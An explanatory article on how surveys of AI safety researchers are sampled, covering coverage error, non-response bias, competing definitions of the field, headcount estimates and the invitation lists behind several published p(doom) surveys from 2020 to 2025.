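# Who Answers Surveys of AI Safety Researchers: Sampling Frames and Selection Bias

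## How a survey gets from a field to a number

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse, or systems pursuing goals their makers never intended. It includes policy and strategy as well as technical work on AI systems. Since 2020, people in the field have repeatedly surveyed their colleagues on how dangerous they expect AI to become, when they expect machines to match human abilities, and which research deserves priority. People tend to quote the results in one short sentence, such as "AI safety researchers put the risk at 30%". "Risk" here usually means existential risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. It is harder to find out whose answers the 30% is based on.

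*Existential risk from AI survey results*, a 2021 forum post, reports a survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Its author worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The survey had two questions, and 44 people answered. Their answers averaged about 30% on one question and 40% on the other, with medians (the middle answers) of 20% and 30%. The author warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied. The campaign group PauseAI includes the 44 as a single entry, "AI Safety Researchers", in its *List of p(doom) values*, a web page that ranks well-known people by the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. A short note there gives the number of respondents and the year, but doesn't mention the other 73 or so people who did not reply.

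In August 2020 Carlier, Clarke and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers for their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* and heard from 75, whose median estimate was about 10%. Within nine months, then, surveys of "AI safety researchers" produced median estimates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The wording of the questions differed, but one of the 2020 organisers pointed out that their question was broader and should, if anything, have drawn higher answers. The two surveys also went to different mixtures of people. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an account of the 2020 results on the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, says unusually plainly that the 10% describes people who already worried about AI and had built their careers on that worry.

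Sometimes a number attributed to a group of researchers doesn't come from a survey. A summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes an estimate above 10% to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", one of the leading AI companies, but the article's source is a post on X by one of them, Evan Hubinger.

Much early AI safety work came out of two overlapping networks. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a web forum for essays on reasoning, probability and AI. Its members are used to putting numbers on their beliefs, and "p(doom)" began as shorthand among them. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use money and careers where they do the most good, and its online centre is the EA Forum. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the movement's growing focus on AI as an existential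 threat, along with critics' complaint that speculative futures draw attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Many people in companies, universities and government institutes now work on AI safety without belonging to either network, and people disagree about where the field ends.

### From 1,000 researchers to 29%

Survey methodologists call their standard account of how surveys go wrong total survey error. *Better Surveys Better Data* (2026), a set of slides from APPAM, an American association for policy analysis, takes this account from a 2009 textbook by Groves and colleagues. It defines survey error as the gap between what researchers want to know and what they get. Some of that gap comes from how people answer, for instance when they misread a question. The rest comes from people the researchers never hear from, mainly through coverage error, sampling error and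 non-response bias.

Suppose there are exactly 1,000 AI safety researchers, and their estimates of existential risk would average 20% if someone could collect them all. A survey organiser wants to find that average. The 1,000 researchers are the target population, the group that the survey is meant to describe.

To reach them, the organiser needs a sampling frame, which is a list or channel through which members of the population can be contacted. This organiser's list has 600 of the 1,000 on it, mostly staff of well-known safety groups. The 600 worry more than their colleagues do, averaging 24%, while the 400 missing people, scattered over university departments and ordinary company teams, average 14%. Even if everyone on the list answered, the result would be 24%, four points above the average for the whole field. Those four points are coverage error, the error that arises because the frame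 leaves out part of the population or includes people outside it. Here it equals the share of the field that is missing times the difference between the listed and the missing: 0.4 × (24 − 14) = 4. The same list can cause no coverage error on a question where the missing people think like the listed ones, and a large error on another question.

Outsiders on the list also distort the result. If the organiser had forgotten to remove 50 former colleagues who had moved to product work and whose answers average 6%, the list's average would fall to 22.6%, which happens to be closer to the true figure.

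After deleting them, the organiser has time to chase 300 people and draws their names at random from the 600. The 300 happen to average 25%, but another draw might have given 23%. This is sampling error, the chance variation that comes from hearing from only some members of the population. It favours neither direction and shrinks as the draw grows. If the organiser had invited all 600, the sampling error relative to the list would have been zero.

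Of the 300 people invited, 110 answer. The response rate, the number who answered divided by the number invited, is 37%. Those who reply tend to be people who find the subject urgent, and their answers average 29%. The 190 who don't reply would have averaged a little under 23%, but the organiser never learns this. The gap between the respondents' average of 29% and the average of 25% for everyone invited is non-response bias. It arises when invited people who answer have different views on the question from those who don't.

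Survey methodologists distinguish unit non-response, in which a person ignores the whole survey, from item non-response, in which a person takes part but skips a question. Unit non-response is usually much larger. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys machine learning researchers at large, reports in the *FAQ* on its 2023 survey that only 15% of the people contacted took part, but on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

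| Stage | People | Average estimate | What moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 1,000 | 20% | |
| On the list | 600 | 24% | Coverage error, +4 |
| Invited | 300 | 25% | Sampling error, +1 |
| Answered | 110 | 29% | Non-response bias, +4 |

The organiser publishes 29%, and can see only the last row of the table and the headcounts of 600 and 300. The organiser cannot tell from the 110 answers that the field's average is 20%. A bigger survey run the same way would not help much, because inviting the whole list would remove the one percentage point of sampling error and leave the other eight.

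The response rate doesn't measure coverage either, because it is calculated only from the people invited and so leaves out the 400 who weren't on the list. An organiser who wrote to 50 close colleagues and got 45 replies could report a response rate of 90% after hearing from less than a twentieth of the field.

The last step is to choose the number that other people will repeat, which means choosing a question and either the mean or the median of its answers. The 2021 survey of 44 people had four possible figures, from 20% to 40%, all correct summaries of the answers. The mean is usually higher than the median in this kind of survey, because a few respondents near 100% pull it up and nobody can answer below zero.

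### Nobody has the list of 1,000

We know the coverage error in the invented field because we know its population. There is no known complete register of real AI safety researchers. The profession requires no licence or membership, and people move in and out of it without changing their job title.

The nearest substitute is a count of jobs. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a forum post, estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, 600 of them technical and 500 not, up from about 400 in 2022. Its author started from a hand-made spreadsheet of known organisations. When a reader pointed out some that were missing, the author replied that they had never come up in the search and promised to work on adding them. An estimate like this is useful for scale, since it shows that the 44 people who answered in 2021 equal about one in nine of the 2022 figure, though the years do not match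 and a full-time equivalent is not the same as a person. It does not give an organiser names to write to, and it will tend to miss people who do safety work at places not usually thought of as safety organisations.

The problem is milder for machine learning researchers in general, because organisers can define the population by a rule that outsiders can check, such as having published in certain venues. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people, every author from six venues whose contact details it could find, and 2,778 replied. Critics can still question whether the people who replied represent the rest.

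Without a register, surveys of AI safety researchers also can't be corrected by weighting, the method pollsters usually use for unrepresentative samples. Weighting counts some answers more than others so that the sample matches known shares of the population. If people under 30 make up 20% of a country but 10% of a sample, each of their answers counts double. Nobody knows the corresponding shares for AI safety, such as what fraction of the field works at universities or came to it through effective altruism. Weighting could not fix the invented survey even if the shares were known, because no one from the missing 400 is among the 110 who answered.

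### Random draws and volunteers

Drawing 300 names from 600 made the invented survey a probability sample of its list. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), the disclosure rules of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, define such a sample as one whose members the researchers select "with a known non-zero probability from a known frame". Each person on the list had one chance in two of being selected, but the other 400 people in the field had none, so the survey was not a probability sample of the field. Any sample that doesn't meet the definition is a non-probability sample. AAPOR (2022) gives as examples opt-in online panels and participants whom researchers recruit through social media or personal networks.

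The distinction determines whether a margin of error is meaningful. If the organiser repeated the draw of 300 a thousand times and heard from everyone drawn, the thousand averages would cluster around 24%. Because each person's chance of selection is known, a statistician can calculate in advance how widely those averages would scatter. The margin of error measures that scatter. It doesn't account for the 400 people off the list or the 190 who didn't respond. If the organiser applied the textbook formula to the 110 answers anyway, the margin might be about five points either way, and the true 20% would still lie outside it.

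A survey of volunteers involves no random draw. Suppose the organiser posts a link on a forum and 110 people fill in the form. A member of the field who never opens the forum has no chance of taking part, while one who reads it daily and loves the subject is almost certain to. Nobody knows how likely the people in between are to take part. The formula for sampling error still gives a result, because it needs only the 110 answers and their spread, but that result describes a random selection that never took place.

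This is why AAPOR treats the two kinds of sample differently. Researchers with a probability sample report the sampling error. Researchers without one may report a measure of precision only if they define it and describe the statistical model behind it, including how they checked its assumptions. Otherwise, they have to state that they report none. Some pollsters use such a model and publish a "credibility interval". It is written with a plus-or-minus figure, like a margin of error, but AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) cautions that the assumptions behind it may be hard to validate and that the results may change with them.

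Dominitz and Manski (2024) argue that the ordinary margin of error is too narrow even for election polls, because it covers only sampling error. They propose a total margin of error based on the mean square error, which is the variance from chance plus the square of the bias. Since nobody knows the bias in a real poll, they use the largest value the mean square error could have. In the invented field, where the bias is known to be eight points, chance adds almost nothing to the total.

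Surveys of AI safety researchers seldom use a random sample like the draw of 300. The field is small enough that an organiser may as well invite everyone within reach, as the 2021 survey's author tried to do at seven groups. The author chose the groups and the 44 respondents chose to answer, so neither step was random.

### Three ways in

For want of a register, organisers have used three kinds of channel, often in combination.

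Some survey teams work from lists of organisations. They choose research groups that they regard as part of the field and write to the staff, either directly or through a gatekeeper, a person inside the organisation who decides which colleagues receive the survey. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett counted 135 invitations and 75 answers, so they could report a response rate. However, the choice of organisations determines much of the result before anyone has answered.

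Others survey an event or a cohort, such as conference attendees or the fellows of a training programme. The survey organiser then has a complete list of the group, but somebody else put that group together for another purpose. How closely it resembles the field depends on whom the conference or programme admitted.

The third channel is the open call, a public invitation that anyone who sees it may answer, usually a post on LessWrong or the EA Forum. The surveyors don't know how many people saw it. If 110 members of the invented field answered, 250 might have seen the post, or 900. The published number would be the same either way, and nobody could calculate a response rate or separate coverage error from non-response bias.

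Even a survey's organisers may have to guess who answered it. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reuses data from a survey run in early 2021 by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people into the field. The analyst at first described the respondents as people the organisation had worked with before. One of the survey's organisers corrected this in the comments, writing that most were strangers because the team had spread the link as widely as it could. She inferred from the times the answers arrived that about half had probably come from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety.

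## Who counts as an AI safety researcher

A survey organiser has to decide who counts as an AI safety researcher before drawing up a list, and the field has no agreed rule. Some organisers go by what people call themselves, and others by employer, publications, funding, daily work, or whether someone has formed a view on existential risk. Depending on the test, the field consists of a few small teams or more than 13,000 people.

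### Tests of membership

Self-description is the most open test. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers, recruited mostly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), and required only that they "self-identify as working on AISE-relevant research". AISE is the paper's abbreviation for AI safety and AI ethics, so scholars of discrimination in hiring software could take part, as could people who study deceptive models. The team kept the rule loose to include independent researchers, governance practitioners who may not publish, and people whom narrower definitions of AI safety might put off.

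Bo and colleagues applied a stricter rule to invitations, writing to conference attendees who met a minimum such as "at least one published paper or a senior position in a relevant organization". A junior policy analyst with no publications could have answered the survey after seeing the team's social media post, but probably would not have been invited.

Survey organisers can check someone's employer more easily than a self-description. For the 2020 *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sought "prominent AI safety and governance researchers". In practice this meant people at leading research organisations, twelve of which they name, and some independent researchers. Selecting by employer excludes a professor who runs one safety project in an ordinary computer science department. It also includes people at a listed institute who work on something else, unless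 the organiser adds a condition.

The 2021 survey of 44 people was meant for anyone at the chosen organisations "who researches long-term AI topics", or who had "done a lot of past work" on them. Even so, some respondents ticked neither the box for technical safety research nor the one for governance and strategy. The author had first planned to ask only technical safety researchers at five organisations, but at a colleague's suggestion added strategy and forecasting researchers and the staff of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work.

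In 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett added a condition based on how much people had thought about the risk, rather than on their work. They wanted answers only from those "who have taken time to form their own views" on AI's existential risk, and told respondents not to estimate the likelihood of any scenario they had considered for less than an hour. The researcher who ran the 2021 survey later guessed that his own screen would admit more people who work on making AI safe but had thought little about forecasting the risk. He thought the 2020 screen would admit more people who had spent a day working out a careful estimate but worked mainly in another area, such as biosecurity.

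A publication test requires no judgement about individuals. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They listed 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model check every paper that matched at least one term. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The method finds people whom a list of safety organisations would miss, but it also counts a student who played a minor part in one relevant paper as a member of the field. Only 4,564 of the authors had two or more papers in the collection.

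Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because they aren't peer-reviewed. That excludes a good deal of AI safety writing. In the comments on his 2022 headcount, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Stephen McAleese cites a study of AI safety preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical essays on the subject. The combined number of preprints and posts grew from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022, and the posts grew much faster than the preprints. A conference-based test doesn't count someone who publishes only on the forum.

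Funding is a less explicit criterion. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of which harms safety research covers, cites a 2023 description of the field by Ahmed and colleagues as a community with shared commitments, shared methods and overlapping funding networks. A survey organiser who used grants as the test would contact everyone funded by a few foundations. This would include independent researchers and students who appear on no staff page, but miss company employees and academics on ordinary government grants.

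### Headcounts

McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* uses the employer test and counts about 1,100 full-time equivalents. He searched the web for organisations, with help from an AI research tool, and estimated their staff from their websites. The total consists of about 620 staff at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 organisations doing policy, strategy or advocacy. His 2022 figures for these two groups were 300 and 100.

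A commenter who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, objected that McAleese's count was really "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". McAleese agreed. His count would leave out someone who splits their time between safety and other work and thinks of themselves as a language model researcher.

The individual entries are rough too. The same commenter put the technical staff of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 18, where McAleese had 10. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, where the table had 30. Other entries may be too high. McAleese put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25, but someone there guessed that about a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. The technical table also lists Apart Research twice, at 10 and at 40, and the total includes both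 entries. Most readers who commented on this thought the undercounting outweighed the overcounting.

As a cross-check, McAleese counted researchers who had tagged their own Google Scholar profiles "AI governance", and found 45 in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. This rise is larger than the fivefold growth in his count of non-technical staff, but part of it may come from people relabelling work they already did.

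### A few teams or 13,000 authors

Counting researchers by their daily work produces the smallest field. In June 2026 Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett published *PSA*, a short post whose original title was a claim that almost nobody was working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. They had met someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community was working out how to align superintelligent AI. They list the people doing this work as the Alignment Research Center, probably a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered people at universities or on their own. They describe the rest of the community as doing indirect work, such as testing what models can do, assessing risks, writing policy and studying how models go wrong. They acknowledge that they are not alignment researchers themselves by this definition.

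The replies were mostly about which work to count. One commenter estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work if the count includes those who improve the supervision of current models or study their inner workings. Another asked why theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center should count when making present-day models more honest does not. A third suggested that the list was narrow because methods that work on today's models may depend on those models being weak. Nguyen and Barnett changed the title to say that almost nobody is "directly" working on "superintelligent" alignment, and called the original needlessly provocative.

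Counts based on publications are far larger. Of Roytburg and Miller's 20,690 authors, 9,634 had papers that matched only safety terms and 3,792 had a mixture of safety and ethics. That makes 13,426 people with some safety work over six years, about twelve times McAleese's 1,100, although his figure covers only one year. The total depends heavily on the inclusion rule. Requiring two papers instead of one cuts the authors with only safety papers from 9,634 to 1,233 and raises the mixed share from 18% of all authors to 51%, partly because an author with more papers has more chances to match both lists.

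Much of the excess is research on robustness (how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs) and on explaining models' decisions. Silva excluded ordinary work of this kind and defined safety as "aligning, interpreting, or securing highly capable systems" against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A language model sorted 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract. It put 2,182 in the safety class, with the yearly count rising from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Even in this class, few authors work directly on the dangers the public associates with the field. Interpretability (the study of models' inner workings), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training make up 72% of the papers. Only 28 papers deal mainly with keeping control of uncooperative models, deception by models, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risks.

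*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) would widen the field further, drawing on studies of safety in aviation, medicines and internet use as well as writing about human extinction. Bo and colleagues treat safety and ethics as one broad community, but note that the two have developed separately. They cite Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose literature review found that researchers on the two sides sometimes confront each other, ignore each other, work in separate areas or try to connect the two fields. Roytburg and Miller found that over 80% of collaborations stay within one side. An organiser who asks safety researchers to pass a survey on will therefore reach few people in ethics, however broadly the organiser defines the field.

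### How the boundary changes the average

Suppose that the 1,000 members of the invented field, whose estimates average 20%, fall into three groups. The 200 who work on controlling future superintelligent systems average 40%, the 300 who study the safety of current models average 20%, and the 500 who work on policy and security testing average 12%. The organiser's original definition of the field excludes another 2,000 people, who study robustness, fairness or AI law and average 5%.

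| Who counts | People | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Control of superintelligent systems only | 200 | 40% |
| Also safety of current models | 500 | 28% |
| Also policy and security testing | 1,000 | 20% |
| Also robustness, fairness and law | 3,000 | 10% |

Each person's opinion is the same in every row. Four organisers could each choose a different row as their target population, hear from every member, and publish 40%, 28%, 20% and 10%. None of them would have made a survey error, because coverage error and non-response bias are measured against the organiser's chosen target. But if an organiser means to describe the 1,000 and only has a list of the 200, the 20-point difference is coverage error. A reader who sees only the words "AI safety researchers" can't tell whether two results differ because of coverage error or because the organisers chose different targets.

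The same arithmetic can produce a false trend. If the field consisted of the first 500 people in one year, and the 500 in policy and security testing joined over the next three, a repeated survey would show the average falling from 28% to 20% even if nobody had changed their mind. Readers might conclude that researchers had become more optimistic. The field has grown fast enough for this to matter. If McAleese's figures are roughly right, at least 700 of the 1,100 posts in 2025 were either created after 2022 or missed in his count for that year.

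The evidence is mixed on how far opinions differ between the inner and outer rings. Astral Codex Ten recalls a survey of AI experts that Müller and Bostrom ran between 2012 and 2014. Respondents from the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, and those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. Bo and colleagues asked their respondents to rate four risk scenarios, including human extinction. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers largely agreed on how serious each risk was, though the governance group saw the risks as closer at hand. Respondents gave ratings on a scale instead of probabilities, and with only 25 to 32 people in each group, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Everyone in the sample had also chosen to identify with safety and ethics research.

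### Concern as a condition of entry

Some definitions of the field include worry about catastrophe. Silva reports that Ahmed and colleagues describe its members as people with shared commitments to long-term and catastrophic risk. If a survey of that community finds that its members worry about catastrophe, the result is partly due to how the community was defined.

Suppose that AI researchers hold a wide range of estimates of existential risk, and that everyone with an estimate above 10% moves into safety while everyone else stays put. Because of this entry rule alone, the average estimate among safety researchers must be above 10%, whether the actual risk is one in a thousand or one in two. The same is true of any other threshold.

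Nobody applies such a rule in practice, but softer versions can bias a sample in the same direction. The 2020 screen for people who had formed their own views does not require them to be worried. However, someone who dismisses the subject after ten minutes' thought is unlikely to come back to it, while someone who becomes worried may spend years on it. Career choice has a similar effect, since few people would give up another job to prevent something they thought almost impossible.

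Some people enter the field for reasons other than concern about catastrophe: the problems are interesting, the job is good, or they care about lesser harms. One respondent to the 2021 survey gave about 2% on both of its questions about existential risk from AI. Views can also change after people join the field. In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said that since their first year in the field they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario, in which a single hostile system quickly takes over the world. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett caution that this may be because respondents had come to think other disasters would happen first.

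Averages may also be high because specialists have studied the arguments and become worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to basic AI safety concepts. If so, some low estimates from outside the field come from people who have never encountered the arguments for concern. A high average among safety researchers is consistent with their having been worried before they entered the field or having become worried through study. To separate these explanations, a survey organiser would need something more, such as what members believed before they joined, or a membership test that does not refer to catastrophe.

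Silva had a similar problem, because most research on social bias in language models counts as ethics under the study's definitions. Silva concedes that the finding that research on race falls under ethics is therefore "partly true by construction", and so added measures that don't depend on the label, including a count of how many safety papers mention race at all (8 of 2,182). Opinion surveys rarely include such a check.

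### Narrow and broad definitions

One argument for a narrow definition is that people who work on methods of controlling advanced AI know more about whether a particular method is likely to work. Adding 2,000 lawyers and fairness researchers to a survey on that question would mostly add guesses. A narrow definition also keeps readers from overestimating the effort going into a problem, which was Nguyen and Barnett's reason for writing. But it excludes many of the people most likely to disagree, and members of a narrower group share more teachers, employers and assumptions.

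Advocates of a broad definition can point out that 77 of the 93 respondents to Bo and colleagues' survey identified with more than one research area, so a sharp line would divide individual researchers' work as well as separate researchers from each other. Silva objects to a narrow definition on moral as well as practical grounds, arguing that people who restrict "safety" to catastrophic risks have already decided whose harms count as a catastrophe and whose count as mere bias.

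The broad definition is better for questions about priorities. People who have chosen to work on superintelligence have already decided whether present or future harms deserve more attention, so a poll of them will reflect that decision. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) asked 272 people, whom it called "AI experts" instead of safety researchers, to compare 24 risks, from false information to dangerous capabilities. Even this broader group gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current practices continue. But the threshold for a catastrophe included losses above 100 billion dollars or a million deaths, far short of extinction.

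Neither a narrow nor a broad definition works well for the question people ask most often, how likely an existential catastrophe is. A narrow definition mostly covers people who may have entered the field because they were worried about catastrophe, while a broad one includes many who have hardly thought about it. Survey organisers can at least state which population their results describe and, if each group has enough respondents, report separate averages for people who meet the narrow definition and those who meet only the broad one.

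### People most tests miss

Companies employ many people who reduce the harm AI systems do but have no connection to the safety community. They filter dangerous requests, attack products before release, or try to make models more truthful, and their job titles may mention security, reliability or policy. They are easy to miss by every test because they may not describe themselves as AI safety researchers, often can't publish, and don't need grants. In McAleese's technical table, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together have 90 people, about one in seven of the technical total, and there is no entry for Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese company. A commenter on Nguyen and Barnett's post argued that staff who make commercial models more honest are learning how to supervise more capable systems but don't publish what they learn.

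Researchers who study the side effects of safety measures can also fall outside the boundary. Silva lists papers in which researchers found that toxic-language removal, hate-speech detection and alignment training harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. These researchers know how safety techniques behave in practice, but they present and publish their work as ethics, so a narrow keyword list or a list of safety organisations would probably not include them.

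Sampling frames also leave out researchers because of language and location. The only Chinese university group in McAleese's technical table is a team of ten at Peking University. A commenter pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly call themselves AI safety groups. Among Bo and colleagues' respondents, 47% were in North America, 44% in Europe, and fewer than one in ten anywhere else. Sampling from conference papers probably covers Asia better, because many researchers there publish in English at the large machine learning conferences. It would still miss a researcher who writes in Chinese, Japanese or Korean for a national journal, or a government official in Seoul who tests models but doesn't publish.

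## Invitations through organisation lists and hand-picked names

Most surveys of AI safety researchers for which the number of invitations is known began with a list of organisations, often with some independent researchers added. The organiser collects names from staff pages and publications or reaches researchers through gatekeepers, sends the survey and a few reminders, and divides the number of responses by the number of invitations to get the response rate.

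The method's main advantage is that the organiser can calculate a response rate, and may even know which people did not answer. Personal links make the count more reliable. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the paper on the survey of AI experts that Müller and Bostrom ran between 2012 and 2014, explains that each participant received their own link, so people without an invitation could hardly answer. Müller and Bostrom couldn't get individual addresses for the members of one association, so they wrote to its mailing list.

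The number of people invited is less certain when someone else passes on the invitations. Rob Bensinger, the MIRI employee who ran the 2021 survey of 44 people, wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He relied on a representative of each organisation to reach current staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI's representative preferred to include too many people and thought that five to eight of them might not fit Bensinger's description. OpenAI's representative posted the survey in a chat channel of 85 people, told them to answer only if they fitted the description, and then guessed how many did. CHAI's representative gave a number from memory.

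The total of "about 117" invitations therefore includes some guesses. If the guesses were ten people too low, this would only lower the response rate from 38% to 35%. The bigger effect is on who received the survey, because each representative applied their own idea of who belonged to the field in addition to Bensinger's.

Organisers accept this because people are more likely to answer someone they know. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey, told Scientific American that she generally doesn't respond to emails from strangers "asking me to do more work". Müller and Bostrom assumed that most experts in two of their groups had never heard of them, and those groups had lower response rates. A message from a colleague avoids this problem, but only at places where the organiser already knows whom to ask.

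The method's main weakness is the list itself. The field has no register to copy from, so organisers list the groups they have heard of and take seriously, and the survey leaves out the rest. Asking experts for more names helps only somewhat, because people tend to recommend people they know. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that insularity was one of the mistakes its participants most often saw in the AI safety movement. If they are right, asking more experts may add few new names, because the experts may know much the same people.

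### Four lists, 2020 to 2025

In August 2020 Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to people at twelve named organisations and to independent researchers those organisations had recommended. The twelve included MIRI, FHI, CHAI, Open Philanthropy, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Washington think tank Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Montreal machine learning institute Mila, and the Partnership on AI, an association that includes large technology companies.

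Bensinger's May 2021 list covered those first four organisations, OpenAI, people who had recently left OpenAI, and DeepMind. Only 27 of his 44 respondents gave an affiliation: ten at FHI, six at OpenAI, five at MIRI, four at Open Philanthropy and two at CHAI. FHI's share may be large partly because its representative had sent the survey out widely. Three of the ten FHI respondents ticked neither the technical safety research box nor the governance and strategy box.

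Schuett, one of the 2020 organisers, used a more deliberate procedure three years later. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do, where AGI means systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. The team first chose sectors (AGI companies, universities, civil society, and a remainder that included government and consultancies), then organisations in each sector, then people in each organisation, and then added some experts from elsewhere. They call this a purposive sample, meaning that they picked people for their knowledge instead of drawing them at random. They judged knowledge by publications and job roles, but also considered whether people were available and willing to take part.

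They invited 92 people and 51 responded, after reminder emails and an online workshop where they encouraged the 21 attendees to fill in the survey. They describe their 55% response rate as high compared with earlier surveys of AI researchers. But a list chosen partly for willingness to respond will have a higher response rate than other lists. In the invented field of the first section, the organiser invited 300 people and 110 replied (37%). If the organiser had correctly predicted that 100 of those people wouldn't reply and left them out, the same 110 replies would have produced a rate of 55%. The published estimate would still have been 29%, nine points too high.

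The 2023 survey also shows that weighting can reveal little about the bias in a hand-picked list. Respondents from AGI companies, about half the sample, agreed most with the proposed practices, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. Giving the three sectors equal weight would lower the overall average only from 1.39 to about 1.35. But every group came from the same list, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it was probably biased towards experts they knew and probably missed some leading ones. They suggest that future surveys include safety engineers, people from aviation and nuclear power, and researchers early in their careers. They are less worried about the small sample because they think the 92 include many of the leading experts in a small field, though they decided themselves who counted as a leading expert.

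The most recent of the four surveys, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), built its invitation list from research topics. It asked which technical research on AI reliability and security would do the most good. The team divided the subject into 105 areas, starting from a 2024 overview by Anwar and colleagues and revising it after talks with about 15 experts. They then invited the first authors and some co-authors of the papers they cited as examples of each area, along with people found through literature searches or suggested by other experts. An area missing from the 105 would have contributed no example papers, and so no authors.

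Respondents rated only the areas they knew, so the people who rated each area had probably already decided it was worth working on. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. Someone who had left a topic because it seemed hopeless could have rated it low, but the organisers had built their list mainly from people who published on that topic.

O'Brien and colleagues also used their list to target follow-up invitations. They wrote to 470 people in December 2024, saw which areas had few responses, and wrote to 45 more experts in those areas in February 2025. If they had posted a link on a forum instead, they could have seen the gaps, but not whether they came from too few invitations or too few replies.

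| Survey | How the organisers chose people | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2020 | Twelve named organisations, plus independent researchers | 135 | 75 | 56% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Seven groups, five through a representative | About 117 | 44 | 38% |
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | Sectors, then organisations, then individuals | 92 | 51 | 55% |
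| O'Brien and colleagues, 2024–25 | Authors of key papers, plus recommendations | 515 | 53 | 10% |

The two lists with the highest response rates are short, and their organisers worked at or near many of the organisations on them. A longer list includes more people the organisers don't know, who reply less often. It therefore reduces coverage error but increases the risk of non-response bias.

### Who was not there

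The 2020 list left out OpenAI and DeepMind, two companies that were openly trying to build AGI. Bensinger invited people at both, but nobody in his results gave DeepMind as their affiliation. The published answers don't show whether DeepMind staff were among the 17 people who gave no affiliation, the survey reached few people there, or those it reached chose not to reply. So neither of the two early surveys on existential risk has an answer that a reader can attribute to someone at DeepMind.

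The gap could affect the averages. The six OpenAI respondents in 2021 gave an average estimate of 21% for the risk from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the lowest of any declared affiliation. If people at DeepMind held similar views, both surveys missed some of the lower estimates in the field, but six respondents are very weak evidence for that.

In the 2023 survey of AGI practices, 25 of the 51 respondents worked at AGI companies. That survey did not collect existential risk estimates, so it can't fill the company gap in the earlier two surveys. Every organisation that the 2020 and 2021 organisers named is in the United States, Britain or Canada. None is a government body or a group known mainly for work on discrimination or labour rights.

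### Five people at 80%

The 2020 survey's existential risk estimates had a mean of 23% and a median of 10%. Answers to Bensinger's second question, about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, had a mean of about 40% and a median of 30%.

Many people in the field would first explain the difference between the 2020 and 2021 results by the share of respondents from MIRI, whose staff are known for pessimism about AI. In 2020, one of the 43 respondents who gave an affiliation worked there (2%). In 2021, five of 27 did (19%). One of the 2020 organisers gave these figures when the 2021 results came out, to help explain the difference, and Bensinger replied with averages for each group. Readers can recalculate his 40% from these figures and averages.

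| Respondents in 2021 | People | Mean answer | Points contributed to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared MIRI | 5 | 80% | 9.1 |
| Declared another affiliation | 22 | 27.8% | 13.9 |
| Declared no affiliation | 17 | 44.6% | 17.2 |
| All | 44 | 40.2% | 40.2 |

The last column is each group's share of the 44 people multiplied by its mean answer. Bensinger also published the anonymised answers, and the group averages in the table match them. One respondent with no declared affiliation gave a range from 10% to 90% instead of a number, so that group's 44.6% is the average of the other 16. Leaving that person out changes the overall average and the average without MIRI by no more than half a point each.

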